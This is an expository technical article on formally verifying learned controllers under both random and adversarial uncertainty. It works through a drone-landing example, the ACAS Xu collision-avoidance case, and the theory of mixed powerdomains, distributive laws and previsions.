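# Verifying learned controllers under both chance and adversarial uncertainty

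## What it means to verify a learned controller against chance and an adversary

A learned controller is a program that repeatedly chooses a machine's next action, using a rule that comes from training rather than from an engineer. Researchers call this rule a policy. It is usually a neural network that takes in sensor readings and outputs an action. Verifying a policy means proving something about how the machine behaves under it in every situation that a model of the world allows. This is stronger evidence than testing the policy in many situations and counting the accidents.

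Two kinds of uncertainty make such a proof difficult. Some events have known odds, such as a sensor error that occurs once in a thousand readings. Others have no known odds, such as what another pilot will do or which of two processes on the flight computer will run first. Probabilistic model checking, a branch of formal verification, puts both kinds into one model. It uses probability theory for the events with known odds, cautiously assumes that the others turn out as badly as they can, and computes the resulting chance of disaster.

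### The models

The simplest model contains only chance. A Markov chain has a set of states, a starting state, and for each state s a known probability P(s, s′) of moving to each state s′ at the next step, with

Σ P(s, s′) = 1, summing over all s′.

The next state depends only on the present one, so the probability of a finite run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, P(s₀, s₁) · P(s₁, s₂) · … . Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues show in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* how these products determine the probability of events over infinite runs, such as "the drone crashes at some point".

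A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choice. Each state s has one or more actions, and each action a has its own distribution P(s, a, s′) over next states. At each step, an action is chosen, and then the next state is drawn at random from that action's distribution. The choice of action is nondeterministic, which means only that the model assigns no probability to it.

Until something resolves those choices, there is no such thing as "the probability of a crash". A function has to do it. Where the choices belong to the controller, the function is the policy, π(s) = a. Where they belong to the world, it is the adversary, σ(s₀ s₁ … sₙ) = w, which can depend on the whole history of the run and can even randomise. Mathematically these are the same sort of object, and the names float about a good deal; Forejt and colleagues list strategy, scheduler and policy as other words for adversary. It is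 less confusing to keep "policy" for the controller's rule and "adversary" for whatever resolves the remaining choices against the controller. (Nobody need believe that the world is hostile. The adversary is a way of taking a maximum.)

A drone landing in wind involves choices of both sorts. Write P(s, a, w, s′) for the probability of reaching s′ when the controller does a and the wind does w. With both sides open the model is a stochastic game, a class that Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, treat separately from MDPs. Training closes one side. Once the network exists, its action in s is π(s), and what remains is

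P_π(s, w, s′) = P(s, π(s), w, s′),

an MDP in which only the wind still has a choice. This is the induced model. Fix an adversary σ as well and it shrinks to a Markov chain, in which every event has a probability Pr_σ. The worst-case failure probability from s is then

p_max(s) = sup_σ Pr_σ(the run from s ever reaches an unsafe state),

where the supremum runs over all adversaries. Kwiatkowska and colleagues define verification as a claim about every way of resolving the choices, and synthesis as the search for one good way. For a learned controller the training run has already done the searching, without any guarantee, and the universal claim is what is left to check: does p_max stay below the limit that the designers can accept?

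The supremum ranges over infinitely many adversaries, most of which depend on history in complicated ways. But a theorem shows that in a finite MDP, some adversary that never randomises and always makes the same choice in the same state attains the maximum probability of reaching a given set of states. Model checkers such as Storm, introduced in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), can therefore compute this probability to a stated precision or check it against a threshold. Most of them rely on value iteration, which applies the one-step equation repeatedly until the values settle.

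### A drone landing in wind

Suppose the drone is above its pad and the trained policy's action there is "descend". At each step the wind is either calm or gusty, and nobody knows the odds. The drone crashes, lands, or is still flying at the end of the step.

| Wind | Crash in this step | Land in this step | Keep flying | Average number of steps | Crash eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm throughout | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 1.7 | 0.033 |
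| Gusty throughout | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 3.3 | 0.10 |

The values in the last column can be calculated with one line of algebra. Let x be the probability of an eventual crash in constant calm. To crash eventually, the drone must either crash in this step, with probability 0.02, or keep flying, with probability 0.40, and crash later, with probability x. So x = 0.02 + 0.40x, which gives x = 0.02/0.60, about 0.033. In constant gusts, x = 0.03 + 0.70x, so x = 0.03/0.30 = 0.10. Adding the probabilities of a crash in the first step (0.03), the second step (0.70 × 0.03), and so on also gives 0.10.

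Over the whole landing, the gusts triple the risk of a crash, even though they add only one crash per hundred steps. They raise the crash probability per step by half and double the number of steps the drone spends in the air, and these two factors multiply. Comparing only the crash column would miss the second factor.

In the air, p_max is 0.10, and the adversary attains it by always choosing gusts. If it instead chose calm for one step and gusts from then on, the risk from that step would be 0.02 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.06. A calm step lowers the risk whenever it occurs, so no other strategy can exceed 0.10.

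An action with a lower immediate risk can be more dangerous in the long run, so comparing actions one step at a time can miss the worst case. Parker's lecture slides *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2011) include a small MDP in which the adversary has two actions. It can end the run with a fair coin toss, which reaches the target with probability 0.5, or take a gentler action that reaches the target with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns the run to the start. Taking the gentler action once and then tossing the coin reaches the target with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Taking the gentler action twice before the toss raises the probability to 0.755, and repeating it forever raises it to 1.

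### What to treat as chance

Volk and colleagues name noisy sensors, degrading hardware and deliberate randomisation in distributed protocols as sources of chance. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a similar list, which includes unreliable communication links and, more surprisingly, the presence of humans. Others would not assign probabilities to human behaviour. The line between chance and adversarial uncertainty depends partly on which frequencies the modeller judges reliable.

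Stoelinga, in *An introduction to probabilistic automata*, gives four reasons for leaving a choice open in a model, and three apply directly to the drone. First, the modeller may not want to stipulate how the environment behaves, which here includes other agents and the weather. Second, components that run in parallel can take their steps in any order, and the system should work whatever their relative speeds. Third, some parameters are known only roughly. Stoelinga's example is a channel that loses a message with probability either 1/200 or 1/100. Because an adversary may randomise between the two, this covers every loss rate in between. (Interval MDPs build such bounds into the transition probabilities themselves, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), calls the adversary who picks the values "nature".) The fourth reason is to leave the implementer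 some freedom, which matters more for specifications than for a finished controller. Parker adds another reason, which is that the modeller may have left out detail on purpose. If the model lumps all heights below ten metres into one state called "low", that state doesn't record the drone's exact height, so the safe thing is to leave open which of the behaviours possible at those heights comes next.

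Stoelinga argues against giving every open choice equal odds, because a probability is a substantive claim about how the system behaves. If a fair coin flip decided whether each step was calm or gusty, about half the steps would be gusty in the long run, by the law of large numbers. Leaving the choice open doesn't imply this, or even that all sequences of calm and gusty steps are equally likely.

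In the drone example, assuming a uniform distribution over the wind understates the risk on a gusty day, and the estimate depends on how often the wind is drawn. If a fair coin decides the wind at each step, the drone crashes with probability 0.025 per step and flies on with probability 0.55, so the eventual risk is 0.025/0.45, or about 0.056. If a single toss before take-off decides the wind for the whole flight, the risk is the average of 0.033 and 0.10, or about 0.067. Both estimates would meet a requirement that at most 8 per cent of landings end in a crash, but the drone would break it on a gusty day, when the risk is 0.10.

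This mistake is easy to make in simulation, because a simulator has to pick an option whenever it reaches an open choice. Statistical model checking estimates probabilities from many simulated runs. In their slides on it, *On-the-fly Confluence Detection for SMC*, Hartmanns and Timmer describe picking uniformly at random as the standard technique and label the result "some value". That value lies between the minimum and maximum probabilities, and the confidence interval around it measures only sampling error. The accompanying paper, *On-the-fly Confluence Detection for Statistical Model Checking*, shows that simulation remains sound for open choices that make no difference to the answer, and gives an algorithm that detects some of them during the run. This result doesn't cover the drone's wind, which does affect the answer.

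The opposite error is to give the adversary too much power. If the wind could blow at any strength, every drone would crash, and we would learn nothing about the policy from the verdict. A worst-case result is informative only if the limits placed on the adversary are supported by an argument.

### One decision and the whole flight

Much of the work on verifying neural networks models neither the drone nor the wind. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, distinguish step-wise verification, which examines a single decision of the network, from multi-step verification, which examines the closed loop in which the policy acts, the world responds, and the policy sees the new state and acts again.

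A step-wise problem consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of bad outputs, and the policy fails if

there is some x in X with f(x) in Y.

In the survey's example a robot has an obstacle straight ahead. X contains every sensor reading within a small distance of the true one, and the property is that "forward" never gets the highest score. No model of the environment comes into it, so general-purpose network verifiers apply directly. Exact answers are NP-hard, meaning that the worst-case cost of known methods grows exponentially with the size of the network, but the tools are mature and this is where most of them work. Multi-step verification asks for something else. Starting from any state in a set X₀ and following the policy,

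s_t is never an unsafe state, for any time t ≥ 0.

The first property does not imply the second, and the drone makes it plain why. Suppose a verifier has proved that the network outputs "descend" for every sensor reading near the true one. The proof is correct, and it holds equally well for a drone that crashes in 3 per cent of its landings and for one that crashes in 10, because nothing in it refers to what happens after the output. Marzari and colleagues add that a policy steers itself into the states it will meet next, so small errors can compound and carry the run outside the regions that anyone checked. (The implication fails in the other direction too: a bad output does no harm if no run ever arrives at the input that triggers it.)

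The best-documented case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers used an MDP to compute a large table of turn advisories, and a proposed version compressed the table about a thousandfold into 45 neural networks. These networks became a standard benchmark, mostly for checking step-wise properties, such as whether the system commands a turn when an intruder is dead ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead checked the closed loop. They assumed that sensors were perfect and that the aircraft followed every advisory instantly. They also limited the adversary to flying in a straight line at constant speed, because a faster intruder that manoeuvres maliciously can defeat any system.

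A backward search from collisions usually found a failure of the original networks in under a minute. In one failure, the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, which is the kind of output a step-wise property requires, but the aircraft is too slow for the turn to prevent the collision. In another, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turn it back into that path.

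Bak and Tran then searched for such cases by simulation, drawing starting conditions uniformly in batches of 1.5 million runs. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch produced about 17 collisions. With the altitude gap closing during the encounter, the average was 0.07 per batch, so at least 93 of the 100 batches had none. In those rarer collisions, the own aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second. Sampling uniformly over an open choice had therefore missed faster cases in this benchmark, including one at 964 feet per second that the backward search had found.

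Closed-loop checks sometimes succeed. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports safety proofs for two simplified, open-source relatives of the system, and states that any such guarantee must include the aircraft's dynamics. Bak and Tran proved safety in 32 minutes for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for a version of the controller that rounds its inputs to a grid. Such work is scarce. Only three entries in Marzari and colleagues' tables of tools and papers reason over more than one step, and the survey finds no standard benchmarks for comparing them.

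Even the closed-loop property is too strict for the drone. It requires that no run ever reach a crash, but the drone can crash in its first step, in calm air, with probability 0.02. Any system that can crash by chance will fail this requirement. It is more useful to ask how probable a crash is under the worst possible wind. Answering that requires a calculation that handles both random outcomes, which have a probability distribution, and wind conditions, which have no assigned probabilities.

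## Powerdomains and the problem of combining chance with adversarial choice

Any such calculation must account for the order of random events and adversarial choices. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and an adversary wins by naming the side that comes up. If the adversary guesses before the toss, it wins with probability 1/2, whatever it guesses. If it guesses after seeing the result, it wins with probability 1.

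The same difference can arise with the drone. Suppose a wall across the landing pad always shelters one side from the wind, and the flight computer tosses a fair coin to choose between landing on the east side and the west. The drone then meets either constant gusts, with a crash risk of 0.10, or constant calm, with a risk of 0.033. If the wind's direction is fixed before the toss, the risk is the average, 0.067, but if the wind can still turn afterward, the worst-case risk is 0.10.

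It helps to list the adversary's plans. An adversary who guesses first has two: heads or tails. An adversary who guesses afterwards needs a response to each side of the coin, which makes four plans: always heads, always tails, repeat what the coin shows, or name the opposite. They win with probability 1/2, 1/2, 1 and 0. So it is always possible to move a choice ahead of a toss, provided that the adversary then chooses among whole plans and not among single moves. The adversary in an MDP has plans of this larger kind, because it sees the outcome of every earlier step before it picks the wind for the next. (A real wind knows much less, but limiting what an adversary can see leads to a harder class of models.)

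### Why the two effects do not combine

A controller consists of smaller programs that run one after another, and it would be convenient to work out the meaning of each program separately and then combine the meanings. Theorists do this by treating chance and open choice as two computational effects. Petrişan, in *Compositionality of Effects in Semantics and Automata Theory*, describes an effect as an interaction between a program and its environment, such as raising an error.

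A monad is a mathematical description of one kind of effect, with a rule for sequencing programs that have it. In the monad for open choice, the powerset monad, a program returns a set of possible results. Sequencing runs the second program from every member of that set and takes the union of the results. In the monad for chance, a program returns a probability distribution. Sequencing runs the second program from every outcome and averages the resulting distributions, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. Each monad also represents a plain result x with its effect, as the set {x} or as the distribution that gives x probability 1. In both monads, a; (b; c) means the same as (a; b); c.

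When a program combines chance with adversarial choice, one step returns a set of distributions, such as the drone's pair for calm and gusts. The second step causes a problem because it starts from a distribution over states, and each state offers its own set of distributions. The result is a distribution over sets, which must be converted back into a set of distributions before the program can continue.

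The obvious way to convert it is to list the adversary's plans, as in the coin game. Write A +½ B for "toss a fair coin, do A on heads and B on tails". If A is a single distribution, then A +½ A = A, since a toss that leads to the same place either way changes nothing. Now let A be the set {x, y}, and offer it to the adversary on both sides of the coin. Two of the four plans ignore the coin and give x or y. The other two pick x on one side and y on the other, and both give the half-and-half mixture. So

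{x, y} +½ {x, y} = {x, y, ½x + ½y},

which has one member too many. An old theorem of Gautam explains the failure. An equation that holds for single elements carries over to sets of them only if no variable occurs twice on the same side, and A +½ A has two As.

Varacca and Winskel, in *Distributing probability over nondeterminism*, use a three-line program to show that the possible results can depend on how the lines are grouped. The first line sets X to 0 or 1 by a fair coin, the second sets X to 0, and in the third the adversary sets X to 0 or 1. If we join the last two lines first, the joined piece can start in either of two states, depending on the coin. The adversary can choose differently in each, so the possible results are "certainly 0", "certainly 1" and the half-and-half mixture. If we join the first two lines first, together they just set X to 0. The adversary then makes a single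 choice from a single state, so the mixture is no longer possible. *noDice* (2026), a paper on probabilistic programs with open choices, cites this dependence on grouping as a difficulty in designing a language with both chance and adversarial choice.

This does not change a single worst-case probability. The largest probability of X = 1 is 1 under either bracketing, because a mixture's probability always lies between those of the distributions it combines. But one bracketing allows X = 0 and X = 1 to both have a probability above 0.4, and the other does not. The bracketing can therefore matter for requirements that set several limits at once, such as limits on crashes and on emergency landings.

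Varacca and Winskel proved that no conversion between the monads for chance and adversarial choice is a distributive law. A distributive law is a conversion that satisfies four equations, which make it agree with the sequencing rule and the treatment of plain results in each monad. A theorem that Jon Beck published in 1969 uses such a law to combine two monads into one. Varacca and Winskel credit Gordon Plotkin with the idea for their proof, which is short enough to give in full.

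Suppose a fair coin decides which options the adversary can choose from: {a, b} on heads, {c, d} on tails. Suppose also that a distributive law converts this into a set R of distributions over the four letters. The law must give the same result whether we merge letters before or after applying it, so we can test R by merging letters.

1. Merge a with c, and b with d. Both menus become {a, b}, so the adversary gets that menu with certainty. One of the four equations requires the law to convert a certain menu into "certainly a" and "certainly b", with no mixtures. Every distribution in R must therefore lie entirely on {a, c} or entirely on {b, d}.
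2. Merge a with d, and b with c. By the same reasoning, every distribution in R lies entirely on {a, d} or entirely on {b, c}. Taken with step 1, this means that every distribution in R is certain of a single letter.
3. Merge a with b, and c with d. Each menu now has one item, so the adversary has nothing to decide, and another of the equations requires the answer to be ½a + ½c. But R contains only certainties, and merging letters cannot turn a certainty into a coin toss.

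### What each repair gives up

Since mixtures keep turning up, we can include them from the start. A set of distributions is convex if, whenever it contains μ and ν, it also contains pμ + (1 − p)ν for every p between 0 and 1. Regina Tix and Michael Mislove independently built a semantics from such sets. In it, an open choice means taking the union and then adding all the mixtures. For the drone's next step, this gives the line segment between the calm distribution and the gusty one. A convex set mixed with itself stays the same, and the three-line program has one meaning however we bracket it.

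With convex sets, the adversary may also randomise its choices. Varacca and Winskel proved that a distribution belongs to a program's convex set exactly when some adversary, possibly a randomising one, produces it. Allowing randomisation doesn't change worst-case failure probabilities, since the adversary can't raise them by randomising.

In the opposite order, chance draws a set first and the adversary then picks from it. Suppose the adversary wants heads and chooses between two tosses of a fair coin after seeing both. It gets heads unless both land tails, so with probability 3/4. But a choice between two copies of the same thing should be equivalent to one copy, and one toss gives heads with probability only 1/2. Keimel and Plotkin (2016), in *Mixed Powerdomains for Probability and Nondeterminism*, showed that requiring all the usual laws in this order leaves a theory that ignores the coins'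 odds and has "no quantitative content".

Varacca and Winskel's own repair leaves the sets alone and changes the distributions. An indexed valuation is a list of results with probabilities, in which the same result can occur several times, once for each way of reaching it. After the first two lines of their program, the list contains the result 0 twice, each time with probability 1/2, and the adversary can respond differently to the two entries. With lists in place of distributions, a distributive law does exist, and it matches adversaries that never randomise. What goes is the equation A +½ A = A. A program that tosses a coin and ignores it no longer means the same as a program that never tosses it, which is awkward for anyone who wants to simplify a model before checking it. (The two repairs are closer than they look. An adversary that cannot tell which branch it came from can make up for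 that by tossing a coin.)

More recent work keeps both the sets and the distributions and relaxes the law instead. Gabriella Böhm was the first to study such weakenings, and Richard Garner noticed that one of them, which drops one of the four equations, suits effects of this kind. Step 1 of the impossibility proof relies on the dropped equation. Without it, a menu {a, b} that comes up with certainty can convert into all the mixtures of a and b, and the contradiction does not arise.

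Alexandre Goy and Daniela Petrişan found a weak distributive law for plain sets and finite distributions. Goubault-Larrecq (2024), in *Weak Distributive Laws between Monads of Continuous Valuations and of Non-Deterministic Choice*, extended the approach to topological spaces. It works on every space for demonic choice, and on narrower classes of spaces for angelic choice and for the two together. The combined monads turned out to be ones that Goubault-Larrecq had already defined in 2007. A later paper, *Distributing Retractions, Weak Distributive Laws and Applications to Monads of Hyperspaces* (2025), gives an easier way to recognise the combined monad, using two maps whose composite takes a kind of convex hull. Weak laws therefore explain why convex sets were a good choice.

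### Giving the choices names

The walled landing pad shows another defect of convex sets. Swapping two program steps should make no difference if neither uses the other's result, but here it changes the convex set. Settling the wind and then tossing the coin gives a crash probability of 0.067, while tossing the coin first gives anything from 0.033 to 0.10.

Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, show how deep this goes. Write t ⊕ u for the adversary's choice between t and u, and suppose that the following laws all hold:

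- a choice between two copies of a thing is that thing, for ⊕ and for +½;
- the order of the alternatives doesn't matter, for ⊕ and for +½;
- independent choices can swap: (s ⊕ t) +½ (u ⊕ v) = (s +½ u) ⊕ (t +½ v).

Each looks harmless. Together they give

t ⊕ u = (t ⊕ u) +½ (t ⊕ u)
= (t ⊕ u) +½ (u ⊕ t)
= (t +½ u) ⊕ (u +½ t)
= (t +½ u) ⊕ (t +½ u)
= t +½ u,

and the adversary has turned into a fair coin. Something has to go. Convex sets give up the swapping law, and indexed valuations give up both that and the law about copies of a coin toss.

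Liell-Cock and Staton propose naming every adversarial choice. If the same name occurs in two branches of a program, the adversary must answer the same way in both, but it can answer choices with different names separately. All the laws above still hold, except that t ⊕ u and u ⊕ t are equal only after exchanging the two answers to the named choice. This blocks the second line of the derivation, which exchanges the alternatives in one copy of the choice but not in the other.

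Liell-Cock and Staton give an example that uses an urn with unknown contents. A fair coin selects one of two branches. In the heads branch, a draw from an urn decides between red and green, and in the tails branch, a draw decides between red and blue. If both branches use the same draw, the possible distributions lie on a line from "certainly red" to "green or blue with equal odds". If each branch has its own urn, they fill a region with four corners, one of which is "red or blue with equal odds". Convex sets cannot distinguish these cases when the program is composed from its parts, and they give the larger region for both. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that composing programs with named choices never gives a larger set than composing their convex sets, and sometimes gives a smaller one.

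In the drone example, using one name for the wind in both branches gives 0.067, while using two names allows 0.10. The smaller figure is correct only if the modeller has reason to believe that one choice governs both branches. That might be true of a breeze that holds steady throughout a landing, but not of a second pilot who can see which side the drone is heading for.

Liell-Cock and Staton also show that their theory is as coarse as it can be. Equating any more programs would either equate programs with different convex sets or break the laws of composition. But the theory covers only finitely many outcomes and does not yet cover loops. The drone's program is a loop that runs until the drone is down, with a new choice of wind on every pass and no preset limit on the number of passes.

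### Loops and valuations

Domain theory, the branch of mathematics that gives meanings to programs with loops, treats a loop as the limit of what it has achieved after one pass, two passes, and so on. In constant gusts, the drone's landing builds up like this:

| Passes | Crashed | Landed | Not yet settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.270 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.051 | 0.459 | 0.490 |
| 3 | 0.066 | 0.591 | 0.343 |
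| Limit | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0 |

The probabilities of the settled outcomes add up to less than 1 until the limit, and they only ever grow. To say precisely that one row approximates the next, we need an order on such partial distributions, and the usual tool is the continuous valuation. It is a function μ that gives each open set of outcomes a number from 0 to infinity, such that

- μ(∅) = 0;
- if U is contained in V, then μ(U) ≤ μ(V);
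- μ(U) + μ(V) = μ(U ∪ V) + μ(U ∩ V);
- if a family of open sets is directed, meaning that any two of them lie inside a third, then μ of their union is the least upper bound of their values.

One valuation lies below another if it assigns every open set a value no greater than the other does. The rows of the table form an increasing sequence under this ordering.

Valuations are defined on open sets because an open set is a good model of an observable property, one that finite observation can confirm. In a space with finitely many separate states, every set is open, and a valuation is a list of non-negative weights. In more complicated spaces, valuations are closely related to measures, the standard objects of probability theory. Goubault-Larrecq cites a result that, on a broad class of spaces, every continuous valuation extends to a measure.

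On a discrete set of states, if two distributions each add up to 1 and one lies below the other in the order, they are equal. *An Adequacy Theorem Between Mixed Powerdomains and Probabilistic Concurrency* (Neves, 2025) proves a more general form of this result. It makes sense for loops, where approximation means settling some of the remaining probability, because a finished run has none left.

### The three mixed powerdomains

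A powerdomain is an ordered space of sets that represent the possible results of a program with open choices. A mixed powerdomain does this for programs that also toss coins, so its elements are convex sets of valuations. There are three mixed powerdomains, one for each sensible way to compare such sets. The set ↓A contains every valuation below or equal to some member of A, and ↑A contains every valuation above or equal to some member.

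| Mixed powerdomain | Elements | A lies below B if | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower, or angelic | Non-empty, closed, convex sets | ↓A ⊆ ↓B | Can it happen? |
| Upper, or demonic | Non-empty, compact, saturated, convex sets | ↑B ⊆ ↑A | Must it happen? |
| Biconvex | Convex lenses | Both conditions hold | Both |

A closed set here contains everything below its members and the limits of its rising sequences. A saturated set contains everything above its members. Compactness is a topological condition that makes a set behave in some respects like a finite one. A lens is a non-empty set that is compact in a suitable sense and contains everything between any two of its members. In the lower powerdomain, a program ranks higher when it has more possible outcomes. In the upper one, it ranks higher when it has fewer, because a guarantee about all outcomes is then easier to satisfy.

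The powerdomains differ when a program might never finish. If the wind can also produce an updraught that holds the drone in the air forever, the drone may neither crash nor land, and the result in that case is the valuation that is zero everywhere. In the lower powerdomain, the set does not change, because zero lies below every valuation and so already belongs to every closed set. In the upper powerdomain, the set must include everything above zero, which is every valuation, so it guarantees nothing about landing. The biconvex powerdomain records both the outcomes the drone can reach and the possibility that it never reaches one.

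For a single event, each of these reduces to one or two numbers. *The Theory of Traces for Systems with Nondeterminism and Probability* (Bonchi, Sokolova and Vignudelli, 2018) studies tests that a system passes with some probability. Its "may" semantics assigns a system the greatest such probability, its "must" semantics assigns the smallest, and the combined semantics assigns the interval between them. Without the updraught, this interval is 0.033 to 0.10 for the drone's crash probability and 0.90 to 0.967 for its landing probability.

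The names can mislead because "angelic" means favourable to the property in question. If the property is "the drone crashes", the angelic powerdomain gives the worst case.

Keimel and Plotkin characterise all three as free algebras. Roughly, this means that each one satisfies the chosen laws of chance and choice, in particular

x +ᵣ (y ∪ z) = (x +ᵣ y) ∪ (x +ᵣ z),

and no equations beyond what those laws imply. (Here x +ᵣ y is a toss that gives x with probability r.) This is the rule about plans from the coin game. The adversary's choice between y and z comes after the toss on the left and before it on the right, and nothing is lost, because only one side of the coin leads to a choice.

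### What the adequacy theorem equates

A verifier can rely on a program's mathematical meaning only if it agrees with what the program does when it runs. A theorem establishing this agreement is called an adequacy theorem. Neves proved one for all three mixed powerdomains and a small concurrent language that extends the probabilistic guarded command language (pGCL). Programs in this language can run pieces in sequence or in parallel, branch, loop, toss a weighted coin, or leave a choice open. The drone's navigation and motor control could be two such programs running in parallel on one flight computer, with the adversary deciding which of them takes each step.

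One side of the theorem describes how the program runs. For a given adversary and number of steps n, the rules of the language determine a valuation that records which final states the program has reached within n steps and the probability of each. The other side is an element of a mixed powerdomain. Neves computes this element from the program text in two stages.

The first stage keeps every intermediate step, because a program running in parallel can interfere between steps. For example, "set X to 0, then set X to 1" ends in the same state as "set X to 1", but another process might read X in between. The first stage produces a tree in which each step leads either to a final state or to a state together with the rest of the program. The second stage reduces this tree to its final states.

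The properties that connect the two sides are built from statements of two forms, where U is a set of final states and p is a number:

- ◇○ₚU: under some adversary, the program ends in U with probability greater than p;
- □○ₚU: under every adversary, the program ends in U with probability greater than p.

Properties with □ exclude adversaries that do not pick a next step. By the theorem, a running program satisfies one of these properties exactly when its element of the powerdomain does. The lower powerdomain handles ◇, the upper one handles □, and the biconvex one handles both. So one program satisfies every such property that another does exactly when its element lies at or above the other's.

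The statements with □ were much harder to prove. Suppose that under every adversary, the drone lands with probability greater than 0.85. Under each adversary, the probability that it has landed passes 0.85 after some finite number of steps. Neves proves that one number of steps is always enough for all adversaries. This is not obvious, because there are uncountably many adversaries and the number of steps they require has no obvious upper bound. The proof generalises König's lemma, which states that a tree has finite depth if every node has finitely many branches and every path is finite.

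For the drone, we can find the bound by hand. Constant gusts are the worst wind for landing, and under them the probability of having landed after n passes is 0.9 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ). This is 0.848 after eight passes and 0.864 after nine, so nine passes are enough under any wind.

### What semi-decidable means in practice

A question is semi-decidable if some procedure eventually answers yes whenever the answer is yes, but may run forever when it is no. Neves shows that the two kinds of question above are semi-decidable. This is surprising at first, because both range over uncountably many adversaries and no procedure can try them all.

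After n steps, the valuations that the adversaries can produce form a convex set with finitely many generators, and the procedure can compute a finite set Fₙ of these generators from the program. Every other valuation in the convex set is a mixture of them. If a mixture gives U a probability above p, then at least one of the generators in it does too, so checking the generators is enough. To confirm ◇○ₚU, the procedure searches F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on for a valuation that gives U a probability above p. To confirm □○ₚU, it searches for an n at which every valuation in Fₙ gives U a probability above p. The step bound guarantees that this second search stops if the property is true.

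The result requires the program's basic operations to be computable and to return finitely many outcomes with rational probabilities. The program's tests and membership in U must also be decidable. A trained network could be one of the basic operations if a computer can evaluate it exactly. Sensor noise that follows a bell curve would not qualify without some rounding.

For someone who has to approve a drone, the main difficulty is that the search can confirm that the drone is unsafe but not that it is safe. In this example, the search needs only five passes to establish that the crash probability may exceed 8 per cent. To establish safety, one must show that no adversary can push the crash probability above the limit. If the limit is 10 per cent, the drone is safe, but the search for a counterexample runs forever. Someone watching it cannot tell a safe system from an unsafe one whose failure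 takes longer to show up.

The search can sometimes bound the risk of a crash indirectly, by confirming a claim about landing. Without the updraught, every run of the drone ends in a crash or a landing, so if the drone lands with probability greater than 0.89, it crashes with probability below 0.11. The search confirms the landing claim after 13 passes. With the updraught added, the drone may never land, so the landing claim becomes false and the method fails, even though the risk of a crash is no higher. The method also fails when the true probability equals the threshold. The claim that the drone must land with probability greater than 0.90 is false, but the computed values keep climbing towards 0.90 indefinitely, so the search never refutes it.

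Adversaries that starve one process forever cause a similar problem in concurrent programs. Ruling them out requires a notion of fair scheduling, which Neves leaves to future work.

The theorem guarantees that a step bound exists but gives no estimate of its size, and the sets Fₙ can grow exponentially. Confirming that the drone must land with probability greater than 0.899 takes 20 passes, and with two kinds of wind on each pass, there are about a million possible sequences. Nobody would search this way for a finite MDP, since value iteration needs only one number per state. The semi-decidability result matters more for programs whose variables can take infinitely many values, because value iteration would then need an infinite table.

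The powerdomains themselves don't require listing distributions. As Neves notes, under mild conditions they are equivalent to spaces of previsions, in which a single function from payoffs to numbers replaces the whole convex set of distributions.

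## Previsions and reasoning backwards from outcomes

A convex set of distributions can grow with every pass through the drone's loop, but any one question needs only a small part of it, so starting from the question takes less computation. We assign a number to each outcome, such as 1 for a crash and 0 for everything else, and find the largest average that the adversary can bring about. A prevision is a function that gives this largest average for every assignment of numbers to outcomes. It lets us calculate backwards, from the values of the outcomes to the value of the program's starting state.

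### Payoffs and previsions

A payoff h gives each outcome in a space X a number from 0 to infinity. It must be lower semicontinuous, which means that for every number r, the outcomes with a payoff above r form an open set. (With finitely many separate outcomes, every function qualifies.) Goubault-Larrecq (2026), in *Just Previsions*, takes the idea of a prevision from Peter Walley's work in economics and defines it as a function F from payoffs to numbers with two properties:

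- it is positively homogeneous, so F(a·h) = a·F(h) for every number a ≥ 0;
- it is Scott-continuous, so raising a payoff never lowers F, and if a directed family of payoffs has least upper bound h, then F(h) is the least upper bound of their values.

What F does with sums separates the main kinds.

| Kind | Condition | Stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | F(h + h′) = F(h) + F(h′) | Expected value under one valuation |
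| Sublinear | F(h + h′) ≤ F(h) + F(h′) | Largest expected value over a set of valuations |
| Superlinear | F(h + h′) ≥ F(h) + F(h′) | Smallest expected value over a set of valuations |

Linear previsions are valuations in another form. A valuation ν gives the prevision F(h) = ∫h dν, and ν(U) is the value of F on the payoff that is 1 inside U and 0 outside. A set E of valuations gives two previsions,

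F(h) = sup ∫h dν (angelic) and F(h) = inf ∫h dν (demonic), with ν ranging over E.

For one step of the drone, E contains the calm distribution and the gusty one. The largest probability of a crash is 0.03, in gusts, and the largest probability of a landing is 0.58, in calm. If the payoff is 1 for either outcome, the largest expected value is 0.60, which is less than 0.03 + 0.58 because neither distribution maximises both probabilities. The smallest probabilities are 0.02 for a crash and 0.27 for a landing, and the smallest expected value is 0.30, which is more than 0.02 + 0.27.

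The worst case for a failure probability is a supremum, and so a sublinear prevision, which corresponds to angelic choice, whereas the worst case for a landing probability is an infimum. The terminology is confusing because Goubault-Larrecq also calls sublinear previsions "lower", after the lower powerdomain, while researchers in imprecise probability call a maximum over a set of distributions an "upper" probability.

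To keep both bounds, one can use a fork, which is a superlinear prevision F⁻ paired with a sublinear F⁺ such that

F⁻(h + h′) ≤ F⁻(h) + F⁺(h′) ≤ F⁺(h + h′).

Setting h′ to zero shows that F⁻ never exceeds F⁺. Forks correspond to the biconvex powerdomain.

### From payoffs back to distributions

Goubault-Larrecq (2025) proves in *Isomorphism Theorems between Models of Mixed Choice (Revised)* that the convex sets in each mixed powerdomain match the previsions of the corresponding kind one to one, under conditions on X that depend on the kind. Under these conditions, working with payoffs instead of sets loses no information. Taking the supremum or infimum over a set gives its prevision. The set for a sublinear prevision F consists of every linear prevision that is at or below F on all payoffs. For a superlinear F, it consists of those at or above F on all payoffs.

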